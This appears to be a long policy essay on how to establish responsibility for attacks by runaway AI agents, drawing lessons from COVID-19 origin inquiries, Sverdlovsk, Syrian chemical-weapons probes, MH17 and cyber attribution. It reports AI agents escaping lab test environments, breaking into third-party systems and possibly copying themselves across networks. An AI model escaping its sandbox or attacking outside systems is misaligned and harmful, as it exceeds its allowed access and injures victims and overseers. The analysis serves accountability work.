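To improve records, Malik and colleagues suggest requiring governments to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorizing an offensive autonomous system. The file would mostly be secret, but someone outside the executive would know of the decision. They looked at committees in six democracies and concluded that at most one, in the United States, could lawfully receive such a notice today.

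### Why hacking laws fit runaway agents badly

When no state is involved, the natural target is the company that built or ran the agent. A person who broke into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal would probably face criminal charges, so criminal law might seem the obvious way to pursue the company.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access computers without authorization. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, interviewed lawyers about how it might apply to that year's AI incidents. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be a stretch to say that any of the companies had intended the break-ins. He expected prosecutors to have great difficulty attributing an agent's intent to the company, even if the agent can be said to act intentionally.

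Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thought the Justice Department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The hacking statute covers recklessness only for damage that follows an intentional break-in. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company intended the agent to break in, or find another law.

The US government did not seem eager to pursue developers over runaway agents. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September 2026 that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. That description would exclude all the developers that had disclosed runaway agents, if their accounts are right.

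A company's knowledge could change this. After the summer of 2026, no major developer can credibly claim it never imagined that a test agent might attack a third party. If its staff saw an agent breaking out and deliberately let it continue, prosecutors could argue that they had accepted the break-in. Internal alerts and messages would then be more important evidence than anything the model wrote.

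A prosecution over the Medicare breach would face a similar obstacle in Australia's federal Criminal Code, because the basic offense of unauthorized access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorized. The code lets courts attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offense, which might make it easier to prosecute one that habitually ignored warnings. But the rules on corporate crime are written for acts by an employee, agent or officer, and it is doubtful that "agent" in this sense includes software.

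### Suing the developer

Civil claims are more promising because many do not require intent. In a negligence claim, the hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused its losses. A test environment that should have been sealed but was connected to the internet would be good evidence of carelessness.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to somebody who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison may be harsher than Nelson intended, because American courts generally hold the owner of a wild animal liable for the harm it does even if the cage was securely locked. Courts have not decided whether to apply the same rule to AI agents.

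A lawsuit could also produce evidence. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents to the people suing it, and in some circumstances to people suing in foreign courts. If the lab were in the United States, the hospital might get logs this way that A's government had requested without success. But the process takes months or years, and the judge may keep the documents confidential.

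Some laws would help less than they appear to. A company that sues under the US hacking statute has to prove a violation of it, which again raises the problem of intent. Australia's new right to sue for serious invasions of privacy requires intentional or reckless conduct. If the agent in the Medicare case reached no patients' records, few individual Australians could show any loss.

The European Union's revised product liability rules go further by covering software, not requiring proof of fault, and letting a court presume that a product was defective if the company refuses an order to disclose evidence. Withheld logs would therefore count against the company, whereas the ICJ did not hold Serbia's withheld documents against it in the case Bosnia brought. But the rules compensate only individuals, so injured patients could sue under them but the hospital could not. They also apply only to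 products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and an experimental agent that escaped from a lab's internal test might never have been placed on the market.

Legal responsibility is harder to establish when an incident crosses borders. Tran (2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*) notes that courts may have to decide which country can hear the case and whose law applies before they consider what happened. When one company trains a model and a company in another country deploys it, the first company's liability is unsettled. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. His claim, which never went ahead, was far simpler than the hospital's would be.

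Compensation without proof of fault would avoid some of these disputes. Tran looks at international arrangements for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, which use strict liability or shared funds to pay victims. A similar fund for AI could pay the hospital while investigators were still arguing about who had run the agent. But Tran doubts that countries competing to build AI will readily agree to share the cost.

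In the United States, politicians were arguing in September 2026 about whether developers should be liable at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it. An exemption would leave victims with fewer ways to recover their losses, and could also remove one of the few legal ways an outsider can force a developer to disclose its logs.

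## What the inquiries into the origin of COVID-19 showed

Doctors found the first cases of COVID-19 in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019. No court could order the city's hospitals and laboratories to hand over their records, although a court can sometimes order a company to do so. The World Health Organization (WHO) has led the international search for the origin of the virus, SARS-CoV-2. Its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) puts the death toll at 20 million or more but could not establish how the pandemic began.

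The virus may have passed naturally from animals to people, perhaps at Wuhan's Huanan market. It may also have escaped during research, perhaps at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses. In either case, the Chinese government had the most evidence and had reasons not to share it.

### The joint study of 2021

In May 2020 WHO's member states asked it to identify the virus's "zoonotic source," meaning the animal it came from, so the request already favored one answer. Two months later WHO and China agreed that Chinese scientists would do the first round of studies and a joint team would review them.

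According to the joint report published that March (WHO, 2021), WHO chose ten outside experts for the team from applicants and government nominees. It sent the list to China, which replied two weeks later that it had no objection. Seven people from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health and 17 Chinese members joined them, and all 34 had an equal say in the conclusions. China could probably have blocked any of the outside experts, though it didn't choose them, and the Chinese members could probably have blocked any finding.

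The study lasted 28 days, from January 14 to February 10, 2021. The visitors spent the first half in quarantine, working by video, and every later site visit had to be agreed in advance. They saw the Huanan market 13 months after the authorities closed it for disinfection. On February 3 they visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where staff told them that safety procedures were sound, but they did not inspect the laboratories.

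The visitors mostly reviewed other people's results. For example, health institutions in Wuhan had gone through 76,253 patient records from October and November 2019 and found 92 possible cases of COVID-19. Later tests and reviews ruled out all 92. But the search used a strict definition that included particular changes in the lungs, so it would have missed milder cases.

The team rated the likelihood of four explanations in words rather than numbers. It called infection through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and direct infection from the original host "possible-to-likely." It called infection through frozen food, which could have put the source outside China, "possible" and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely."

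That last rating was much too confident, because the team had not seen the safety audits or staff health records that might have supported it. When the report came out, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not think the assessment was extensive enough. Fortune (2021) reported that the United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries also criticized the study. Tedros said in WHO's announcement, republished by the animal health organization WOAH, that all hypotheses remained "on the table."

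### What SAGO asked for

In November 2021 Tedros set up a group of 27 scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Its job was to design a general method for investigating new diseases and to assess the evidence on SARS-CoV-2. It could advise WHO and recommend studies, but it had no power to inspect anything.

SAGO met 52 times before it reported on June 27, 2025, and never received original raw data from any source. Its main requests, several of which WHO made on its behalf, went like this:

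| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| 508 viral sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | A Chinese database holds them but has not released them |
| Species, numbers and sources of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and tests at the farms that supplied them | China did not provide the information |
| Audits, staff health records and interviews at Wuhan's laboratories | China refused, and proposed investigating laboratories in other countries |
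| The evidence behind US and German government assessments | The United States gave no access; Germany replied that its report was not finished |

As the last row shows, governments that suspected China of hiding a laboratory accident also kept their evidence from the investigators.

SAGO concluded that the available evidence best supported a natural origin. It could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, because it had almost none of the records it needed to check. That conclusion is fair, but a laboratory accident may have less published support partly because outsiders can't test it. Scientists anywhere can study the public data on animals and viral genes, whereas most evidence of an accident would be inside an institution that won't release it.

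SAGO also failed to get all its members to endorse its report. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked it to leave their names off, and another member resigned two weeks before publication. One scientist who did sign disagreed with evaluating the possibility of a laboratory accident at all. China's National Health Commission said the report contained false information and "groundless" demands, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Two months earlier, the Chinese government had declared in a paper that the work in China was finished and had blamed frozen food from abroad.

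Later publications have not changed this assessment much. In a Nature article excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of SAGO's 27 original members repeated that most of the evidence favored an animal origin and that they could not be certain.

### The scientific evidence

Chinese records list 174 people in Wuhan whose symptoms began in December 2019. Of those with known histories, about 33% had a link to the Huanan market, 23% had a link to another market, and 45% had no link to any market. In 2022, the biologist Michael Worobey and colleagues found that the early patients tended to live near the Huanan market, even those with no known link to it.

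An outbreak that started at the market would produce that pattern. But doctors may also have found more cases there because they were looking there. Under the first case definition, a patient with a link to the market could count as a suspected case without meeting one of the usual medical criteria. The two sides in the Rootclaim debate disagreed about this clue more than any other.

Samples from the market also point toward animals, though less directly. Chinese investigators found the virus in 73 of 923 samples taken from stalls, drains and other surfaces. Some of these samples also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. However, an infected person could have coughed on a stall where a healthy raccoon dog had been. All 457 animals the investigators tested were negative, but SAGO's list of the species tested does not include raccoon dogs.

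The early viruses belonged to two slightly different lineages, A and B, and investigators found both at the market. The virologist Jonathan Pekar and colleagues concluded that a single introduction into humans was "highly unlikely." Several introductions would fit a market full of infected animals better than one laboratory accident. The team's conclusion depends on a model of how often early chains of infection die out and on how well the known cases represent the undetected ones.

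The first argument for a laboratory accident is that the outbreak began in a city with a major center for research on bat coronaviruses. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had a sample of a bat virus, RaTG13, that is 96.1% identical to SARS-CoV-2. Their genomes, each roughly 30,000 letters long, differ in more than 1,100 places, far too many for RaTG13 to be the direct source. A virus later found in Laos is slightly closer, at 96.8%.

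SARS-CoV-2 also has a furin cleavage site, a short feature of its spike protein that helps it infect human cells. Its closest known relatives lack one. In 2018 the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and its partners, including the Wuhan institute, proposed inserting such sites into bat coronaviruses, but the funder rejected the proposal. Nobody has shown that anyone did the work anyway. Similar sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses, so the feature doesn't settle whether the virus came from a laboratory.

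None of this shows that the institute had SARS-CoV-2 or a virus close enough to become it. US intelligence agencies reported in 2023 that they had found no direct evidence of such a virus there, or of an accident. The evidence that the virus came from animals is more specific and, on balance, seems stronger, but nobody has found an infected animal from the supply chain. After the outbreak of SARS, a related disease, Chinese investigators found its virus in 14 of 18 animals at a market in Guangdong.

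Several missing records could separate the two explanations:

| Missing evidence | What would favor animals | What would favor a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from supplying farms in late 2019 | A close ancestor of the virus, or early antibodies in farm workers | Thorough testing that found neither, though this would be weak evidence |
| The institute's freezer inventories, notebooks and sequence files | Complete records with no close relative of the virus | A virus more than 99% identical, recorded before the outbreak |
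| Laboratory workers' health records and stored blood | No sign of infection before the outbreak in the city | Antibodies in workers before the first market cases |
| Full sequences and histories of the earliest patients | The oldest branches lead to animal traders | The oldest branches lead to researchers or their contacts |

Some of this evidence may never have existed, and some has probably been lost. For example, investigators can no longer take blood from raccoon dogs sold in November 2019.

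### Data that disappeared and came back

In 2021 the virologist Jesse Bloom reported that early sequences from Wuhan were missing from a database run by the US National Institutes of Health. The Chinese researchers who submitted them had asked the agency to remove them in 2020, and it had agreed, as its rules allow. Bloom recovered files from cloud storage and reconstructed partial genomes of 13 early viruses.

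The recovered data suggested that the market samples did not represent all the viruses then in Wuhan, but did not show where the outbreak began. The data's removal looked suspicious, but the researchers had already published the main mutations in a journal, which makes it less likely that they were trying to hide them.

In early 2023 Chinese scientists briefly uploaded data from the market to GISAID, an international database, and researchers in other countries saw them. SBS's *WHO urges China to release all data after new clue found* reports that the data showed raccoon dogs had been at the market. Chinese investigators had collected the samples three years earlier, but SAGO learned of the data only from the foreign researchers.

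The raw data also let outsiders check the Chinese team's analysis, which had reported bat and pangolin DNA at the market. Researchers abroad could not confirm that finding. Outsiders given only a summary would have missed both the new clue and the probable error.

### How the intelligence agencies split

US intelligence agencies had access to secret reports as well as most of the published science, and still disagreed:

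| Agency | 2021 | 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural, low confidence | Natural | No announced change |
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory, moderate confidence | No announced change |
| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence | No announced change |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
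| One other agency | Undecided | Undecided | No announced change |

They did agree that the virus was not a biological weapon, and almost all of them judged that nobody had genetically engineered it.

In March 2025 the German newspapers Die Zeit and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had estimated in 2020 that a laboratory origin was 80–95% likely. The CIA's "low confidence" is not a probability, so it is hard to tell whether the German service was more certain than the CIA. Germany has not published the evidence behind the estimate.

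According to the 2021 US summary, the agencies disagreed mainly because they weighed intelligence reports and scientific papers differently and both had gaps. The FBI and the Department of Energy chose the same explanation for different reasons, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Agencies may also differ in how sure they must be before choosing an explanation, so if two teams both thought a laboratory accident slightly more likely, one could report "laboratory, low confidence" and the other "undecided."

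James Erdman, a CIA officer, gave a more troubling explanation in written testimony to a Senate committee in May 2026. Two Republican senators sent the testimony to the agency's director (Paul and Johnson, 2026). Erdman had worked on a review of the origin question for Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence. He said the only basis he could find for the National Intelligence Council's position was a five-to-one vote for natural origin. At the CIA, he said, eight of ten analysts favored a laboratory origin in late 2022, but managers with no scientific expertise changed the conclusion to say that the agency might never "precisely" know.

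Erdman also testified that the CIA's later shift did not rest on significant new information. He said senior officials told analysts in November 2024 to choose one explanation or the other. If so, the CIA changed its public position mainly because its leaders would no longer accept "undecided." The agency announced the change two months later under a new director, which made it look more political than it may have been.

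This is one man's account, and Erdman plainly believes there was a cover-up. The House Oversight Committee's *Testimony from CIA Whistleblower Alleges New Information on COVID-19 Origins* (2023) had reported a claim that the CIA paid analysts to change their minds. Erdman said the agency had not bribed them, although the claim would have helped his case. According to Townhall, the CIA responded to the hearing by repeating its low-confidence judgment and saying both explanations were still plausible.

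Some of the documents behind these judgments are now public, including a May 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory. The report argued that the Wuhan institute had the abilities and research activities needed for an accident, as U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* explains. That is evidence only that an accident could have happened there.

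### Sverdlovsk

Investigators did eventually solve one outbreak that the Soviet government had lied about. In April 1979, people in the city of Sverdlovsk began to fall ill with anthrax, and at least 66 died. Officials blamed contaminated meat. US agencies suspected that spores had leaked from a military laboratory in the city but could not prove it.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had considered the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. They worked from a list of the dead, interviewed families, and mapped where the victims had been during the day.

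*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Farm animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on April 2, shortly before people started to fall ill, whereas cases caused by contaminated meat would not have lined up with the wind.

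The map worked because anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so each victim's location was evidence of where the source was. COVID-19 spreads easily between people, and by February 2020 the cases in Wuhan were distributed much like the city's population. A map of those later cases is little help in finding where the first person caught the virus.

The Soviet government had also failed to control all the evidence. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson's team could do its interviews only because a new Russian government let it into the country. President Boris Yeltsin had already acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Even so, the team did not have an answer until 15 years after the deaths.

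### What investigators should do differently

Investigators need access early, before the emergency response destroys the evidence. Chinese officials had a good reason to close and disinfect the Huanan market, since people were falling ill. The hospital in A would have an equally good reason to wipe its machines and get patient records working again. It should copy the disks before wiping them, even if that keeps the machines doctors need least offline for a few more hours.

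They also need raw data. The joint team saw analyses that Chinese scientists had prepared, and could suggest further ones, but it had little chance of finding anything those scientists had missed or left out. If the company in C reports to A that its logs contain nothing relevant, A should ask for the logs, or at least for a search that A's own experts design.

Letting a suspect approve the investigators makes a report less credible, even if the investigators do honest work. WHO had little choice because it could not enter China without permission, whereas chemical-weapons inspectors have a treaty to rely on. But a team under such limits can still refuse to rate an explanation it could not test. The joint team's report would have been harder to attack if it had marked the laboratory accident "not assessed".

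Conflicts of interest are difficult to avoid, since the people who know a field best often have ties to the suspects. Peter Daszak, a member of the joint team, headed EcoHealth Alliance, which had funded and collaborated with the Wuhan institute. WHO shared members' declared interests within the team and judged that none compromised the team's independence. The Chinese article *WHO releases report on global tracing of COVID-19 origins* (2021) recounts that Daszak praised the institute's openness after visiting it. He may have been right, but his opinion could not reassure anyone who was already suspicious.

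The US agencies had a similar problem. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded some of the research in Wuhan, suggested scientists for them to consult. *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which Gabbard's ODNI released in June 2026, accuses him of manipulating the agencies' conclusions. An analysis in Lawfare replies that the documents show him recommending experts, a normal part of his job, but not steering an assessment. Lawfare's reading is more convincing, but the agencies should still have asked someone else to recommend experts.

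In an AI inquiry, many of the best experts will work for the developer, its competitors, or groups that depend on either for access. Investigators could publish these experts' interests, let them explain the evidence and answer questions, and leave the conclusions to other people.

Finally, investigators should not sound surer than they are. In March 2020 five scientists wrote in *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2* that they did not consider any laboratory scenario plausible. The office of Senator Rand Paul, who has long argued for a laboratory origin, has since published what it describes as Fauci's diary (Office of Senator Rand Paul, 2026). The office says about half the scientists on a call on January 31, 2020 thought the virus looked "constructed."

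Scientists can reasonably change their minds in two months, but the public did not hear about the early doubts, so people who learned of them later had reason to wonder what else the scientists had left out. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) makes the opposite mistake. It presents a lab accident as the virus's true origin, although the CIA had only low confidence in that conclusion.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

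Digital evidence is easier to share and check than biological evidence. A swab from a market stall contains a limited amount of material, and each test uses some of it up. The hospital in A can make identical copies of its disks for A, B, C and anyone else, who can use a hash to check whether their copy has changed. Experts in B could repeat A's analysis instead of trusting it, though they might still ask whether the original was genuine.

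Digital records can also be much more precise about time. Scientists estimate that lineage B first infected a person around November 18, 2019, with a range of October 23 to December 8. The hospital's records would give the time of each command to the second or better, if its clocks were right. That precision would let investigators match them with a model host's logs.

An AI model also cannot arise in nature. Virologists have to ask whether anyone made or handled SARS-CoV-2 before the outbreak, but investigators know that somebody trained the model that attacked the hospital, even if they never identify the developer. They still have to find the operator and work out what that person wanted, and even a complete history of a virus's ancestry would not help with questions like those.

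In other ways AI evidence is worse, because it can disappear quickly. China could withhold records, but patients around the world carried copies of the virus, and the mutations in those copies let foreign scientists estimate when the outbreak began. An AI agent may leave traces only on the hospital's network and in a few companies' logs. One administrator could delete those logs in seconds, or the company could lawfully discard them after six months, whereas SAGO was still asking for records more than five years after the COVID-19 outbreak.

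Logs are also easier to forge than viral sequences. A forged sequence for an early ancestor of SARS-CoV-2 would have to fit a family tree that researchers have built from millions of sequences. A forged session log has to agree only with the company's other records, which the forger may also control, and with whatever the hospital saved.

Fewer people may also control the evidence about an AI incident. Evidence about COVID-19 was scattered among hospitals, markets, farms, blood banks and laboratories, and thousands of people had seen some of it. A single AI company might hold almost all the important evidence about an agent it ran itself, and only a few employees might know where to look. An employee who copied the company's logs would risk leaving a record of doing so, whereas Sverdlovsk's pathologists were able to hide tissue samples from the authorities.

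How an agent spreads would also affect how hard it is to trace. If it attacked the hospital from one server, the investigation might resemble the one in Sverdlovsk, with evidence that still points back to a single place. If it copied itself from one network to the next, most victims would see only the copy that reached them. Investigators would have to find the first infected machine, which might belong to someone who never noticed anything wrong.

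## Neutral investigators

Because China could object to the outside experts who studied the origin of COVID-19, people who distrusted China had a reason to distrust the results. One remedy is a neutral investigator, a fact-finding body that neither the accuser nor the accused controls. The argument for having one rests on four premises:

1. People who distrust the accused will not believe its account.
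2. People who distrust the accuser will not believe the accuser's account.
3. Both groups would believe an outsider who had seen the evidence.
4. The states involved will let an outsider see the evidence.

If all four are true, A should hand the hospital attack over to such a body instead of accusing B.

Suspects and accusers clearly have trouble convincing people. Hugging Face accepted OpenAI's confession, but it could check the confession against its own records. It is much less clear that people would believe an outsider, or that states would let one in. Outside investigators have looked into the chemical attacks in Syria, the loss of Flight MH17 and the bombing of a suspected reactor.

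### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American airstrikes, and agreed to give up its stockpile, but reports of chemical attacks in its civil war continued. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, sent a fact-finding mission that could say only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. In August 2015 all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including Syria's ally Russia, voted for *Resolution 2235 (2015)*, which created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify those responsible.

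The team's most important case was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on April 4, 2017, which killed around 100 people. According to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), the investigators never visited the town. A group that the UN lists as terrorist held it, and somebody had filled the bomb crater with concrete. The investigators also could not compel anyone to give them documents. They worked from interviews, satellite images, medical records, and videos that forensic institutes had authenticated. They tested eight explanations, including that somebody had staged the attack to frame the government.

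Experts concluded that a bomb dropped from the air had most likely made the crater, and Syrian aircraft had been close by at the time. The best evidence was that markers in the sarin matched a precursor from Syria's stockpile. Laboratories could compare the two because Syria had surrendered the stockpile by 2014. The investigators could not identify the aircraft or its base, but they were confident that Syria was responsible. In the same report, they blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack on another town.

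The Syrian Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the report the next day and said it followed American instructions. Russia made more specific objections, according to the United Nations' *Government, ‘Islamic State’ Known to Have Used Gas in Syria*, a record of the Security Council's debate. It complained that the team had worked remotely, had not kept a proper chain of custody, and had visited a Syrian air base without taking samples. The team's head, Edmond Mulet, answered that the base covered about 10 square kilometers and that nobody knew where to look. That is a fair answer, but taking a few samples would have taken little effort and removed the objection.

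Syria's representative also complained that the report used "likely" and "unlikely" 32 times. Investigators who are honest about uncertainty give the accused something to quote against them, but if they hid it, they would lose the trust of people who were still undecided.

Some of those people sat on the Security Council. Ethiopia's representative pointed to irregularities in the report, and Kazakhstan's said the times when victims reached the hospital did not fit the time of the attack. Both countries still voted to keep the investigation going. The team had therefore persuaded most of the Council that its work was worth continuing, but not Syria or Russia.

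Russia ended the investigation by vetoing extensions three times. It cast the first veto on October 24, two days before the report came out, though the United Nations recorded 11 members in favor. Sanders-Zakre notes in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* that Russia left open the possibility of changing its mind once it had read the findings. But Russia vetoed another extension on November 16, and the next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal for just 30 more days, which 12 members supported.

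In June 2018 the OPCW's member states got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let a new team of the OPCW's own staff identify culprits in Syria. No state has a veto among the OPCW's member states, so Russia could not block the decision.

The new team started work in 2019. In January, the OPCW (2026) published the team's fifth report, which explains how the team operates. The team still cannot compel anyone to cooperate, and its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds," which is lower than a criminal court's. The staff who worked on that report came from all five of the OPCW's regional groups, and the outside specialists they consulted had never worked on the incident before. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts six attacks that the team has now attributed to former President Bashar al-Assad's forces.

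Assad's government never gave the team access and called one of the findings "fabricated," according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. After Assad fled the country in December 2024, the new government let the investigators in and gave them documents on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. They could still examine the remains of the gas cylinder because the OPCW had kept them in its own storage since April 2017. The report came out more than nine years after the attack.

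Later discoveries support the investigators' long-standing suspicion that Assad's government had not declared all its chemical weapons, though they don't show who carried out any particular attack. The OPCW reported in May 2026 that its inspectors had found dozens of undeclared weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in what Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* calls the first such work since 2014.

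The findings had few consequences for Assad while he was in power. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, by 87 votes to 15, and restored them in July 2026. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that tougher measures needed the Security Council's approval, which Russia could block.

### How air-accident rules include the suspects

Countries that distrust each other already investigate plane crashes together. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international aviation. The country where the plane crashed leads the investigation and has to protect the wreckage. Four other countries are entitled to a seat:

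| Country | Closest equivalent in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Where the airline registered the plane | Where the operator opened its account |
| Where the airline is based | Where the operator is based |
| Where a company designed the plane | C, where the developer trained the model |
| Where a company built the plane | Wherever somebody retrained the model or built the agent around it |

Their representatives can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence, and take part when specialists read the flight recorders. They normally get 60 days to comment on a draft of the final report. If the lead investigators reject a comment, the country can have it attached to the report, so readers can see what the manufacturer's government disputes.

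An Annex 13 investigation exists only to prevent more accidents. The rules say it is not meant to assign blame or liability, which police and courts do separately. Engineers and pilots are more likely to admit mistakes to somebody who is not building a case against them, and a manufacturer's government has less reason to obstruct the investigation. If the investigators come to suspect a deliberate attack, they have to tell the security authorities.

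This division would work very well for an incident caused by a runaway agent. The lab in C could explain how the agent got out of its test environment without conceding liability, and other labs could fix the same fault. It would work less well for a state attack, because by taking part in the investigation B would learn what the investigators knew and which of its own servers to abandon.

The rules also allow a suspect to lead the investigation. When Iran's military shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, Iran led the investigation because the plane had crashed there. Iran took six months to have the flight recorders read in France. Canada and Ukraine, which had lost many people, rejected Iran's final report as inadequate.

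The investigation went better after an Azerbaijani airliner was damaged over Russia and crashed in Kazakhstan in December 2024. Kazakhstan sent the flight recorders to Brazil, which was entitled to take part because the plane was made there and had no stake in whether Russian air defenses were to blame. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near the plane. In an AI case, A and B might likewise agree to have the logs read in a third country, even if they agreed on nothing else.

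### Flight MH17

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 broke up over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. Pro-Russian separatists controlled the area where the plane fell. Ukraine had the right to lead the safety investigation, but it was fighting the separatists, and Russia was soon accusing it of shooting down the plane. Ukraine handed the investigation over to the Netherlands.

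Five bodies eventually ruled on the case, and each had a different job:

| Body | Its job | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Safety Board, 2015 | Find the cause without assigning blame | A Buk missile hit the plane, fired from somewhere in a 320-square-kilometer area of eastern Ukraine |
| Joint Investigation Team, 2014–2023 | Build a criminal case | The launcher came from a Russian army brigade based in Kursk |
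| District Court of The Hague, 2022 | Try four suspects, none of whom attended | Three guilty of murder, one acquitted |
| Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), 2025 | Decide whether Russia broke the Chicago Convention | It did, because the convention forbids using weapons against civilian aircraft in flight |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2025 | Decide whether Russia violated human rights | Russia was responsible for the deaths |

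Investigators had poor access to the evidence at the start. The separatists gave the flight recorders to Malaysian officials within days, and specialists read them in Britain, but the Dutch could not begin to recover the wreckage until November. Russia told the Dutch Safety Board that it had not kept its raw radar data, then announced in 2016 that it had found some.

Russia had a representative in the safety investigation and used its right to comment on the draft. On the day the Board published its report, the Russian company that makes the Buk presented a rival account. To support it, the company had blown up a warhead next to the front of an old airliner. It argued that the missile was an old type that Russia no longer used and that it had come from territory under Ukrainian control. Both the Russian and Ukrainian armies had Buks, so identifying the weapon was not enough to establish who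 had fired it.

The criminal investigators were not neutral. Four of the investigating countries, the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Malaysia, had lost citizens, and Russia blamed the fifth, Ukraine. A neutral court might have helped, but Russia vetoed a proposed UN tribunal in July 2015. The investigators partly made up for their lack of neutrality by publishing much of their evidence, including intercepted phone calls and photographs of the launcher on the road. Outsiders had found many of the photographs online and worked out where they were taken.

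Their case held up well in court. The Dutch judges acquitted one of the four suspects, so they were not just approving everything the prosecutors gave them. The European judges held Russia liable without deciding whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, because Russia was legally responsible for the actions of both.

But the rulings took 11 years. Russia stopped taking part in the ICAO case in 2024, ignored the European court, and appealed the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. Much of the evidence was outside Russia's control, in fields, on phones and on social media. Investigators might not have that advantage in an AI case.

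### The reactor at Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States said the following April that it had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria said it was an ordinary military building.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Its existing agreement with Syria gave it grounds to ask for access. But neither side had preserved the evidence. Israel had bombed the building without telling the agency about its suspicions, and the United States had waited seven months to share its intelligence. Syria had cleared away the rubble and put up a new building there. The agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, publicly criticized the United States for the delay and Israel for the bombing.

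Syria let inspectors visit in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium that Syria had not declared and could not convincingly explain. Syria refused to let them return. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, relying on the particles, satellite images, Syria's purchases and information from other governments. The agency's board then voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action.

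Israel did not admit to the bombing until 2018. In 2024 inspectors took samples at three other Syrian sites that might have been connected with the reactor and found processed uranium at one.

Investigators in Syria were able to reach a sound conclusion years later because uranium particles and a rusting gas cylinder last for a long time. Logs may not last that long, so if B lets investigators in only after its government falls, they will probably find none.

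### Why cyber attribution has no arbiter

Around the same time, several groups proposed a neutral body for cyberattacks:

| Proposal | Who would take part | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2016–2017 | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | It would examine major attacks that a state might have carried out and publish the evidence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared it to the IAEA |
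| RAND's "Global Cyber Attribution Consortium," 2017 | Technical, legal and policy experts, but no governments | It would investigate major attacks with the victim's cooperation and publish its findings, methods and level of confidence |
| Milton Mueller and colleagues at Georgia Tech, 2019 | Independent researchers and other private groups | They would work as a network, and would earn trust through scientific openness and independence from states |

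The proposals differed mainly on whether to include governments. RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) excluded them so that nobody could dismiss a finding as one country's propaganda. Mueller and colleagues also thought that rivalry between states was the main reason people distrusted attributions. Microsoft's proposal included governments, which would have given the body access to better evidence but also brought their disputes into its work.

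None of these became a body whose verdicts governments accept. Microsoft helped found the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva in 2019, but the institute mainly helps victims and documents attacks.

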